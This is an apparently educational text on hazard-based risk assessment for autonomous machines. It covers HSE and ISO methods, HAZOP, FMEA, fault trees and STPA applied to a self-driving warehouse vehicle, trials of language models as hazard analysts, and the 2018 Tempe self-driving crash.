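# Hazard-Based Risk Assessment of Autonomous Systems

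## The workplace risk-assessment cycle and its assumptions

In a workplace risk assessment, an employer examines what could hurt people at work and whether the precautions are good enough. In Great Britain, *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require every employer to assess the risks to its employees and anyone else its work affects. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, teaches risk assessment as a five-step cycle.

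The same duty covers autonomous systems, meaning robots, drones and vehicles that choose their own actions for at least part of a task. British industry already uses such systems. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, including the control of autonomous vehicles and robots. The cases came from HSE staff and an open online survey, so they show the range of uses but are weak evidence of how common each one is.

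The method uses a few terms with fixed meanings. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a moving forklift truck. Harm is injury or damage to physical or mental health; the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, lists excess workload and bullying among the hazards an employer must look for. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A forklift poses much less risk locked in a shed than reversing through a crowd, although the hazard is the same. A precaution, also called a control measure, removes a hazard or reduces its risk, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the precautions are in place.

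### Five steps and one forklift

One example is a warehouse where a forklift driver moves pallets while colleagues on foot pick orders from the same aisles. The step names below use the classic wording from HSE's leaflet *Five steps to risk assessment* (2006).

Step 1 is to identify the hazards. The employer walks round the site, asks the workers what they have noticed, reads the manufacturer's instructions and checks the accident records. HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*, the current guidance, adds non-routine work such as maintenance and cleaning. The resulting list is well known for a forklift. HSE's *Introduction to workplace transport safety* describes people run over, knocked down or crushed against fixed parts, and people falling from vehicles. Pedestrians deserve most of the attention. According to *Developing a forklift traffic management plan*, guidance from the Australian state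 regulator WorkSafe Victoria, even a slow truck can kill, and more than half of forklift-related deaths have involved pedestrians.

In step 2, the assessor uses that list to work out who might be harmed and how. HSE asks for groups of people rather than named individuals. In a warehouse, these include order pickers, but also evening cleaners and delivery drivers who come in for a signature. By the end of the step, each hazard is linked to a group and an injury, for example "pickers may suffer crush injuries between a reversing truck and the racking". The current guidance combines this step with the next one.

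Step 3 is to evaluate the risks and decide on precautions. The employer judges the likelihood and severity of harm, reviews existing precautions, and decides what else to do, who will do it and by when. HSE asks employers to consider first whether they can remove the hazard altogether. WorkSafe Victoria's *Forklift hazards and risk controls* takes the same approach, recommending that employers remove forklifts from the workplace if possible and otherwise use conveyors or hand stackers, guard rails, pedestrian exclusion zones and speed limiters.

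Some risk usually remains after controls are in place. HSE's *RR1084 Forklift truck reverse sensor systems assessment* reports tests of ultrasonic and radar sensors that stop a truck when they detect an obstruction. The sensors helped, but certain configurations left blind spots through which a pedestrian could approach. An employer who fits such a sensor still has to assess the residual risk.

The employer must reduce risk so far as is "reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a guide for its own inspectors, takes the meaning of this phrase from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. As extreme examples, HSE says that spending £1 million would be grossly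 disproportionate if it spared five staff bruised knees, but clearly not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Let C be the cost of a measure and B the money value of the harm it averts. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the measure is justified only if B is greater than C. Under the legal test, the employer must take the measure unless C is greater than k × B, where k is a number above 1 that represents gross disproportion. The guide gives no value for k, though HSE accepts that it can be larger where the initial risk is larger. Suppose a barrier costs £8,000 and averts harm worth £5,000. It would not be justified under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but if k is 2, the threshold is £10,000 and the employer must build it.

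Few employers ever do this sum. They compare what they have with recognised good practice, and for a forklift there is plenty of it. For a new technology there may be none, and HSE then expects the employer to follow good practice as far as it reaches and to argue the rest from first principles. (Numerical limits on tolerable risk are a separate matter.)

Step 4 is to record the findings and act on them. An employer with five or more employees must write down the significant findings and identify any group of employees especially at risk. Smaller firms do not have to keep a written record, though HSE recommends it. An entry can be as short as "Reversing truck, pickers in aisle 4: barrier fitted, speed limited, floor markings checked weekly". The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", but HSE does not expect it to be perfect. The employer must be able to show that it made a proper check,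 considered everyone affected, took reasonable precautions against the significant hazards, reduced the remaining risk to a low level and involved staff.

Step 5 is to review the assessment. The 1999 Regulations require a review when there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid, or after a significant change in the matters it covers. The 2006 leaflet also suggests a formal review every year or so. The review produces an amended record, and the cycle begins again.

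### The designer's version

An employer assesses a workplace. The designer of a forklift has to assess the machine before it has a workplace at all, and for that task ISO (2010), the International Organization for Standardization, publishes a standard called ISO 12100. It has five actions:

1. Determine the limits of the machine. These include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space in which it moves and in which people work around it, and its working life.
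2. Identify the hazards, and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate the risk of each, from the severity of the harm and its probability.
4. Evaluate that risk, which means judging whether it needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

The fifth action follows a fixed order. The designer first tries inherently safe design (a lower top speed), then safeguards (a sensor that stops the truck), and then information for the user (warning signs and a manual). After adding a measure, the designer checks whether it has created other hazards and, if so, repeats the cycle. For example, a sensor that brakes the truck hard might throw its load onto a bystander.

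Two features of this loop have no exact counterpart in HSE's five steps. The limits come first, so every later judgment holds only within them. Residual risk appears twice, once after the designer has finished and again after the user has added barriers, training and supervision. ISO also cautions against presuming that risk is low because the accident history is short or empty, which matters a good deal for machines that nobody has used for long.

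ISO is revising the standard, with publication listed for April 2027. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds references to the self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence, to remote software updates and to cybersecurity. The 2010 edition has no provisions on these subjects.

### The same truck without a driver

If the employer replaces the forklift with one that drives itself, the law does not change. HSE holds that its goal-setting legislation applies whatever the technology, and that any use of AI that affects workplace safety needs a risk assessment. HSE plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how this works.

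Without a driver, the assessor can delete the entry for falls from the cab, but the truck can still crush a picker. Removing the driver also removes precautions the driver took without being asked, such as glancing over the shoulder, giving a nervous new starter extra room, or going round a wet floor. These were probably never recorded. Software now has to take them, and the assessor needs to know where the software's behaviour came from.

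In the simplest case, engineers wrote the truck's behaviour as rules, such as one that stops the truck if the laser scanner detects an object within two metres. An assessor can read the rule and test it at its boundary, and it stays the same until somebody edits it.

Developers fit a frozen learned component to data, perhaps thousands of labelled images of people in warehouses, and then fix its parameters before delivery. The same image will produce the same output next year as it does today, but no line of code defines a "person". The component can also become less reliable if the lighting changes or the staff get new uniforms, even though its parameters stay the same. Engineers call this gradual change in surroundings or input data "drift".

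Other learned components receive periodic updates. The manufacturer retrains the person detector every few months and releases a new version, which does not change until the next release. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites extensive evidence that even benign updates can have severe unintended effects, especially "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. For example, a detector retrained to recognise people in dim light might get worse at recognising people who are crouching.

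Finally, a component may learn during use by adjusting its own parameters. There is then no release for anyone to test, and two trucks of the same model can begin to behave differently. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that current large language models are mostly static because of forgetting, and warns that a continually learning model could drift into unsafe behaviour through malicious data or by accidentally unlearning its safety training. The paper's argument concerns language models, but the parameters of a truck component that learns during use would also keep changing after testing.

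One truck may well combine a rule-based emergency stop, a person detector that is fixed after training and a route planner that continues to learn, so the assessor has to classify each component separately.

The legal categories are less clear. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Union's new machinery law requires third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Most engineers would take that to mean components that learn during use, but Intertek (2025) reads it to include models frozen after training. Intertek is only one firm, and it sells testing, but a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore its interpretation.

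### Who has to do what

Those who make, supply, install and operate the truck share responsibility for it. Under section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers must make equipment safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it, and tell the customer the conditions for using it safely. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research needed to discover its risks, and installers must ensure that the installation does not make it unsafe. HSE's *Are you a...?* explains that the operator, here the warehouse employer, has to choose suitable equipment, maintain it and train staff. The employer also remains responsible for assessing its own workplace.

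Someone who modifies a machine can take on the role of its manufacturer or designer. HSE gives the example of an installer who fits a motor to a hand-operated gate and legally becomes the manufacturer of a new machine. In ISO's draft revision, "designer" can include a user who makes safety-relevant modifications. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain further protective measures. If a warehouse retrained the truck's detector on its own footage, that might meet the definition, whereas the manufacturer's own planned update would not. The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the industry site Fabrico.

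The employer knows the aisles and keeps the assessment record, but depends on the manufacturer to learn what has changed in the software. The 1974 Act requires suppliers to send customers revised information only when it becomes known that something gives rise to a serious risk. The employer may therefore receive an update that the manufacturer believes is harmless without any notice that would prompt a new look at the assessment.

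### Five assumptions

Neither HSE nor ISO lists the assumptions behind these methods. The assumptions follow from what each step must produce, and a forklift with a human driver meets them well enough that nobody needs to state them.

1. Hazards can be listed in advance. Step 1 has to end with a list, and HSE asks only for what an employer could reasonably expect. The 1974 Act likewise disregards risks that a designer could not reasonably have foreseen. With a learned component, the dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody wrote and nobody has yet observed.

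2. Likelihood can be estimated. For forklifts there are decades of accidents to draw on. Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, worked with practitioners at a large automotive manufacturer whose usual failure analysis relied on historical data and experience from earlier projects. For new intelligent robots that work alongside people, such data was hard to come by. The evidence comes from one company's workshop, but any first-of-its-kind machine presents the same problem.

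3. Precautions fail independently. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a laser scanner also misses one in 1,000, both miss the same person once in a million, provided their failures are unrelated. If dust blinds both together on one occasion in 10,000, the combined failure rate is about a hundred times worse. Copies of a learned component raise the same difficulty across a whole fleet: *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how a robot's surroundings will behave, warns that sharing one saved version of a model creates correlated failures across robots or sites.

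4. The record describes the system in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, limits any safety claim to a specific policy (the learned mapping from sensor readings to actions), robot body and set of operating conditions. Change one of these and the file may describe a truck that no longer exists. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) traces the same difficulty to updated models, changing surroundings and drifting data.

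5. Changes are visible, and infrequent enough to prompt a review. A new forklift arrives on a lorry and everyone notices. A new version of its software can arrive overnight, and under monthly updates an employer who reviews once a year would let about a dozen versions pass between reviews. *Physical AI* calls for each update to come with a decision about which safety checks to repeat. A truck that learns during use offers no such moment, since its behaviour can change on any shift without anyone having released anything.

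## Finding hazards from a description of the system

An employer can find most of a forklift's hazards by walking round the warehouse. A designer cannot inspect a machine that has not been built, and a machine that relies on machine learning may behave well during an inspection but dangerously later. In both cases the analyst has to work methodically through a description of the system. Engineers have four well-known methods for this: HAZOP, failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees and STPA.

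*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), by HSE scientist Colin Chambers, adapts three of them (all but STPA) to one autonomous guided vehicle (AGV), a small self-driving flatbed that works inside a manufacturing cell. It collects raw materials, delivers them to processing machines and carries finished parts to the next station. A learned "black box" makes every steering and speed decision using data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The vehicle has no guide wires or magnetic tracks to follow, and it has to avoid people, pallets, moving equipment and other AGVs on a shop floor that changes constantly.

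### The description comes first

The analyst needs to write down the vehicle's tasks, its operating conditions (lighting, floor surface, other traffic), and who uses it or is near it. The description also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a worker riding on the flatbed or hanging a coat over the lidar, and non-routine work such as cleaning, repair and charging.

The software may resume an interrupted delivery while the technician who cleared the fault is still kneeling behind the vehicle. If the description covers only production shifts, none of the four methods will find this hazard, because each works through the parts, functions or commands that the description contains. The HAZOP worksheet excerpt that Chambers published has five rows, none of which concerns repair, cleaning or charging. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat analysed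 autonomous quarry haulers, which they liken to AGVs, and listed charging and parking alongside loading and dumping.

Leaving something out on purpose is less dangerous, provided the analyst says so. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, examines a system that keeps a car in its lane. Its scope list excludes poor maintenance, faults in the underlying steering and brakes, and perception failures not caused by faulty electronics. Readers can see from the list that somebody else has to cover these.

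Analysts may not understand a machine well enough to describe it. Ghzouli and colleagues report that safety experts often struggle to follow a robot's mission early in a project. They tried giving analysts a behaviour tree, a diagram of the robot's actions and the conditions under which it switches between them. Five practitioners each spent an hour using one to analyse how a robot arm might fail while putting down an item. The diagram seemed to help them understand the mission and think of failures, although choosing the right level of detail was difficult. The study is limited evidence because it had only five participants, recruited partly through existing contacts, but the problem it addresses is probably common.

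### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides the system into parts and lists the parameters of each, such as flow and pressure in a chemical plant or speed and sensor input in a vehicle. The team then combines every parameter with a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "reverse". For example, combining "more" with the AGV's speed gives a deviation in which the vehicle enters the cell too fast. For each combination that makes sense, the team records the deviation, its possible causes and consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action.

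The traditional guidewords suit quantities that can be too high, too low or missing, but a learned component's output can arrive on time, fall within the normal range and still be wrong. Chambers therefore added guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The worksheet also uses "bias amplification" and "generalisation failure".

| Part and parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence | Recommended action |
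|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: sensor input | Misinterpretation | AGV treats a reflective floor as open space | Collision with a structure or person | Validate sensor data in real time; test in more environments |
| Object detection: training data quality | Bias amplification | AGV detects some objects poorly, such as dark ones | Missed obstacle or person | Add unusual cases to the training data |
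| Path planning: model confidence | Overconfidence | AGV attempts a risky manoeuvre with too little clearance | Collision, damaged goods | Build estimates of uncertainty into path planning |
| Control system: state of the algorithm | Drift | Performance degrades and movements become erratic | Unpredictable behaviour, minor collisions | Detect drift in real time |
| Decision-making: feature importance | Generalisation failure | AGV responds wrongly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Deadlock, manual intervention | Build better simulations |

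The safeguards column deserves as much attention as the deviations. For the reflective floor, the worksheet lists remote override and emergency stop buttons, which both depend on a person noticing the problem in time. For drift, it lists periodic software updates, but an update can also make a component worse, so a team reusing the worksheet should add a row for a bad update.

The traditional guideword "more" is so general that the team has to think of the hazard, whereas the new guideword "overconfidence" names a weakness that engineers already know learned systems have. This makes it a good reminder of known problems but probably a weaker prompt for finding new ones. Chambers did not run the same study with the traditional guidewords alone, so nobody knows how many of the five rows a team would have found anyway using a general word such as "incorrect".

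All five rows concern the vehicle itself. For the quarry, Ul Muram and colleagues also applied guidewords to the messages between machines. In one of their rows, the position of a wheel loader reaches the hauler late, and the hauler fails to keep a safe distance. In another, the hauler receives the wrong route and drives into an area where people are working. The hauler itself may be working correctly in both cases. The analysis of an AGV that takes instructions from a fleet controller needs the same rows.

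### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components and traces how their failures affect the system. The US Department of Defense introduced the term in a 1949 military standard. The analyst lists each component's function, the ways it could fail, the effect of each failure on the system, and the cause. In a full analysis, the analyst then rates the severity of each effect, how often the cause occurs, and how likely existing controls are to detect it. Becker and colleagues stopped after identifying the causes because their lane-centering system was still a concept and they had no data for the ratings.

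For the AGV, Chambers gives four rows, each with a numerical priority:

- The vision system misreads its surroundings because of new lighting or unusual object poses. The vehicle leaves its path or fails to detect a person.
- The navigation unit cannot settle on an action, so the vehicle moves erratically or takes longer routes.
- An attacker feeds false input to the sensors, and the vehicle stops and starts suddenly or misses a real obstacle.
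- Corrupted or biased data gets into the training set, and the vehicle performs badly in particular situations.

The fourth row concerns a data pipeline. Much of that pipeline may be at the manufacturer, and an employer who listed only the parts attached to the vehicle would leave it out.

FMEA works well for a brake valve because the valve can only stick open, stick shut or leak, and an engineer can study each case. A learned person detector can fail in as many ways as there are scenes in the factory. Grouping these failures as "contextual misinterpretation" keeps the FMEA table short but gives the test engineer little idea of which scenes to try. FMEA also examines one component at a time, so it can miss accidents that need two things to go wrong together.

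### Fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst works backward from an accident, called the top event, first identifying what could directly cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until only basic events remain, then looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the accident.

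The top event in Chambers's tree is a collision between the AGV and a person or object. Failures of the control system, path planning, obstacle detection and the data pipeline appear below it. The basic events include drift, algorithmic blind spots and an inability to reconcile conflicting objectives. "Insufficient or biased training data" appears twice under the same number, so it is one event with effects in two places.

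A simplified example, with invented gates, shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a collision C happens only if path planning and obstacle detection both fail. Bad training data B can cause either failure. Planning can also fail for a reason of its own, X, and detection for a reason of its own, Y. Then:

C = (B or X) and (B or Y) = B or (X and Y)

The minimal cut sets are {B} and {X, Y}. One bad dataset is therefore enough to hurt someone, even though the design appears to require two failures. A row-by-row table would not make this obvious.

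An analyst has to name the accident before building a fault tree. Ul Muram and colleagues sensibly used HAZOP to find deviations before using fault trees to trace their causes.

Chambers concludes that most of the AGV's AI-related hazards came from the data pipeline and the algorithms. This result was almost inevitable because the study excluded hardware faults and considered only AI-related hazards. Its worksheets are conceptual, and Chambers calls the adapted methods an initial step. HSE funded the work, which does not necessarily represent HSE policy. The case study shows that engineers can fill in familiar worksheets for a machine that uses machine learning, but it includes no trial on a working vehicle to test whether the worksheets catch hazards that people would otherwise miss.

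### STPA

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from 2004 onwards. She started from the premise that accidents in software-heavy systems often happen while every component works as designed. STPA therefore examines commands and the conditions that make them dangerous.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe, then looks for the causes and writes a constraint to prevent each one.

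The loop below is an illustration for the same AGV and does not come from the Chambers study. The loss is an injury to someone in the cell. The hazard is that the vehicle moves towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance.

Operator and fleet controller → driving software → motors, brakes and steering → vehicle and surroundings → cameras and lidar → driving software

The fleet controller assigns deliveries, and the operator can override the software remotely. The software commands the vehicle to accelerate, brake or steer. It chooses among these using an internal picture of its surroundings, which STPA calls the process model. The four types of unsafe command look like this for braking:

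| Type of unsafe command | Example for the AGV's brake |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A machinist steps out from behind a pallet and the software does not brake |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The software brakes hard for a reflection while a worker with a trolley is close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes half a second late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brake when a worker in front crouches out of the camera's view |

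A late braking command makes a vehicle travel further before it stops. A vehicle moving at speed v and slowing at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, slowing at 1 metre per second squared, that is about 1.1 metres. A delay of half a second adds 0.75 metres, which could easily be enough for the vehicle to hit someone.

The crouching worker shows what STPA adds to a failure analysis. The camera works, the detector correctly finds nobody in the image, and the brake releases on command, but the process model is wrong because the software treats "not visible" as "not there". A suitable constraint would prevent the software from releasing the brake until a low-mounted scanner has found the space clear for two seconds. The same reasoning applies to a human operator, who might see an empty aisle on delayed video and override a stop that was keeping someone safe.

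The number of questions grows quickly. The loop has five commands (accelerate, brake, steer, assign a delivery, override), and each can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 20 questions. If the answer also depends on whether a person is near, whether the floor is wet and whether the load is secure, there are eight combinations of circumstances and 160 questions. Becker and colleagues worked through such combinations with six types of unsafe command, then used an algorithm to merge redundant results.

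Finding the causes is harder to do systematically. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Hawkins calls it the most challenging step and says no systematic method exists for it. Becker and colleagues used a checklist of 26 prompts. A checklist helps an engineer remember where to look, but two engineers using it could still identify different causes.

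### How the methods compare

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three of the methods. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and trained them all in fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train-door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups had up to two hours per task and at the end handed in a joint list of software safety requirements, meaning what the software must or must not do.

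| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced roughly a third more requirements than FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so its advantage per minute was small. Its wider coverage may matter more. However, the experiment produced just nine group lists, three for each method, and only five of the students had any background in safety analysis. It also had no independent list of what the groups should have found. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so a requirement found with two methods counted twice, and the figures don't show how much the methods' results overlapped.

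Professional studies are harder to interpret because they count different things. Becker and colleagues applied HAZOP, FMEA and STPA to the same lane-centering system. According to Hawkins, the HAZOP combined seven guidewords with 24 functions and identified 113 malfunctions, while the STPA identified more than 1,000 causal factors. A malfunction might be "steers too far", and a causal factor is one of the many possible reasons for it, so there were bound to be more causal factors. After merging its results, the team had five vehicle-level hazards.

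*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports an analysis at the car-parts maker Continental that found 176 hazards, 27 unsafe commands and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated vehicle. An analysis of a lane-centering system found five hazards. The two teams analysed different systems and used different criteria for what counts as a hazard, so the number of hazards is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is or how good the analysis was.

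Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier study by Leveson and colleagues, which compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended process on an aircraft wheel brake. Leveson's team reported that STPA found hazards in software, human factors and operations that the industry process had omitted. The result is plausible, but it comes from STPA's inventor.

Companies can use more than one method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, STPA and FMEA, with the choice depending on the kind of system and its stage of development. Waymo also built its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves. Hawkins considers FMEA, brainstorming and checklists not particularly effective for autonomous driving because there are too many situations to consider. He names HAZOP and STPA as the usual choices. Since the experimental evidence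 is limited, using two methods with different starting points seems wiser than relying on one.

### A robot that holds patients

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much two methods overlap. Patients must hold difficult positions during a mammogram, and staff cannot support them because of the radiation. A team at the University of York is developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot, to support patients with reduced upper-body strength. The paper analyses the robot's hazards before any clinical use.

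First, radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience helped to describe the session as a workflow of eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. The Spinal Injuries Association, a charity, explained what positioning is like for people with limited mobility.

The team then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. It has five guidewords: omission, commission (acting without a valid trigger), early, late and value. Applying "early" to the arm-positioning stage, for example, raises the possibility that the arms move before the system has confirmed the patient's posture. The team used STPA only for commands and omissions by people. The unsafe actions they identified with it include a radiographer approving a motion plan without checking the safety margins, and a patient moving before the robot has returned to a safe position.

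Many of the hazards involved bad timing or misunderstanding, with no broken component. One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. This could be hazardous if the command arrived while the patient was still shifting in the wheelchair. In the revised version, the robot acts only after start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies from then on.

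The team revised all 19 original requirements and added eight. It attributes 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. The two methods would probably have overlapped more if the researchers had not deliberately avoided repeating SHARD's technical faults in the STPA. They worked from a modelled workflow and expert assumptions, and they do not present the results as proof that MammoBot is safe.

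### Language models as hazard analysts

These methods involve filling in hundreds of cells, and several research groups have tried giving that work to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, argues that language models could make hazard analysis manageable for software developers with little safety training. An obvious worry is that these developers would struggle to notice what the model has left out.

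The largest test so far is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scenarios from a set of 3,000 industrial hazard analyses by certified car-safety engineers. All the analyses concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. Each scenario specified conditions such as the road, weather, speeds and other traffic. The model had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, and another language model scored its answers against the engineers' text. In a sample, those scores agreed closely with ratings by certified engineers.

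Given three worked examples, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for matching the engineers' chain of events in its context. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard accounts as often plausible, but plausible accounts can omit important details. In one example, the engineers described a car that produces unexpected drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's account described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. It omitted the slope and the distance, which both affect whether a driver could recover.

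The scenario printed with that example does not mention a slope, so the engineers may have had information that the model was not given. If so, the model's omission came from an incomplete description, as a human analyst's can.

The models were worse at rating the risk, and the best one scored 0.261 out of 1 on the industry's risk categories. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made some errors more dangerous. Among cases that engineers had placed in a safety category, the share that models judged to need only ordinary quality management rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. These results cover only nine models and one malfunction, and newer models may do better. For now, they support using a model to suggest entries that an engineer then checks.

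*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to prevent omissions. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why none applies. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The paper also lists errors that such tools make without guardrails, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

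Language models sometimes find links between hazards and losses that experts miss. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested a model on 75 hazard-loss pairs from the *STPA Handbook*, the method's standard manual. The model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses. It reported too many links for a radiation-therapy system, but it also found several links that the handbook's expert authors had not marked and that the researchers judged correct on review.

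### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

If the worked examples in the standard manual have gaps, an employer's worksheet will have them too. An analyst can show that the team checked every parameter against every guideword, or every command against all four types of unsafe control action, but a complete worksheet doesn't prove that the team found every hazard. In the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues, the language model writes the control structure freely before the software creates the slots to be filled. If the model omits the maintenance technician, the tool will still fill every slot, but none of the answers will cover the technician.

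A second team can find hazards that the first missed, and comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. If one team finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Two teams that find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, have found 50 different hazards out of an estimated 60. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams tend to read the same description and miss the same obscure hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

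It also assumes that people can tell when two entries describe the same hazard. An early version of the tool by Tetteh and colleagues reported total disagreement between language models that had merely given the same controllers different names. Comparing entries by meaning instead of shared words raised measured agreement on most kinds of entry by 43 to 61 percentage points.

Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the analysed design. Retraining can later change a learned component so that it no longer matches that design.

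The "suitable and sufficient" test in British law does not require a complete list of hazards. An analyst can record the system description, the methods, the people involved and any table cells left empty, with reasons. Stefanakos and colleagues noted each place where a guideword did not apply. If an accident later reveals a missed hazard, investigators can use such notes to tell whether the description omitted it or the team considered and dismissed it.

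## Finding hazards that arise without a fault

A machine can injure someone while every part of it works as built. The AGV, for instance, releases its brake when a worker crouches out of view. Such hazards can also arise because a camera is too weak for a dark road or because the specification leaves out something people do every day. A death in Arizona in 2018 is a well-documented example. The car industry has a separate standard for these hazards.

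### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lights. An operator sat at the wheel, but the software was driving. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

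| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternating |
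| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. It detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

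The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg walked steadily across the road, but after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object with no history. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It also wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers. It might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

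The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, v²/2a gives a stopping distance of about 28 metres from the car's speed at first detection, well within the space available. By the time the software placed the woman in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had roughly 22, so braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision.

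Uber's engineers had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

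Uber's test fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and that their training covered such encounters. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software could not anticipate it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalkers, keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and brake hard even if this would only reduce the impact.

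### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

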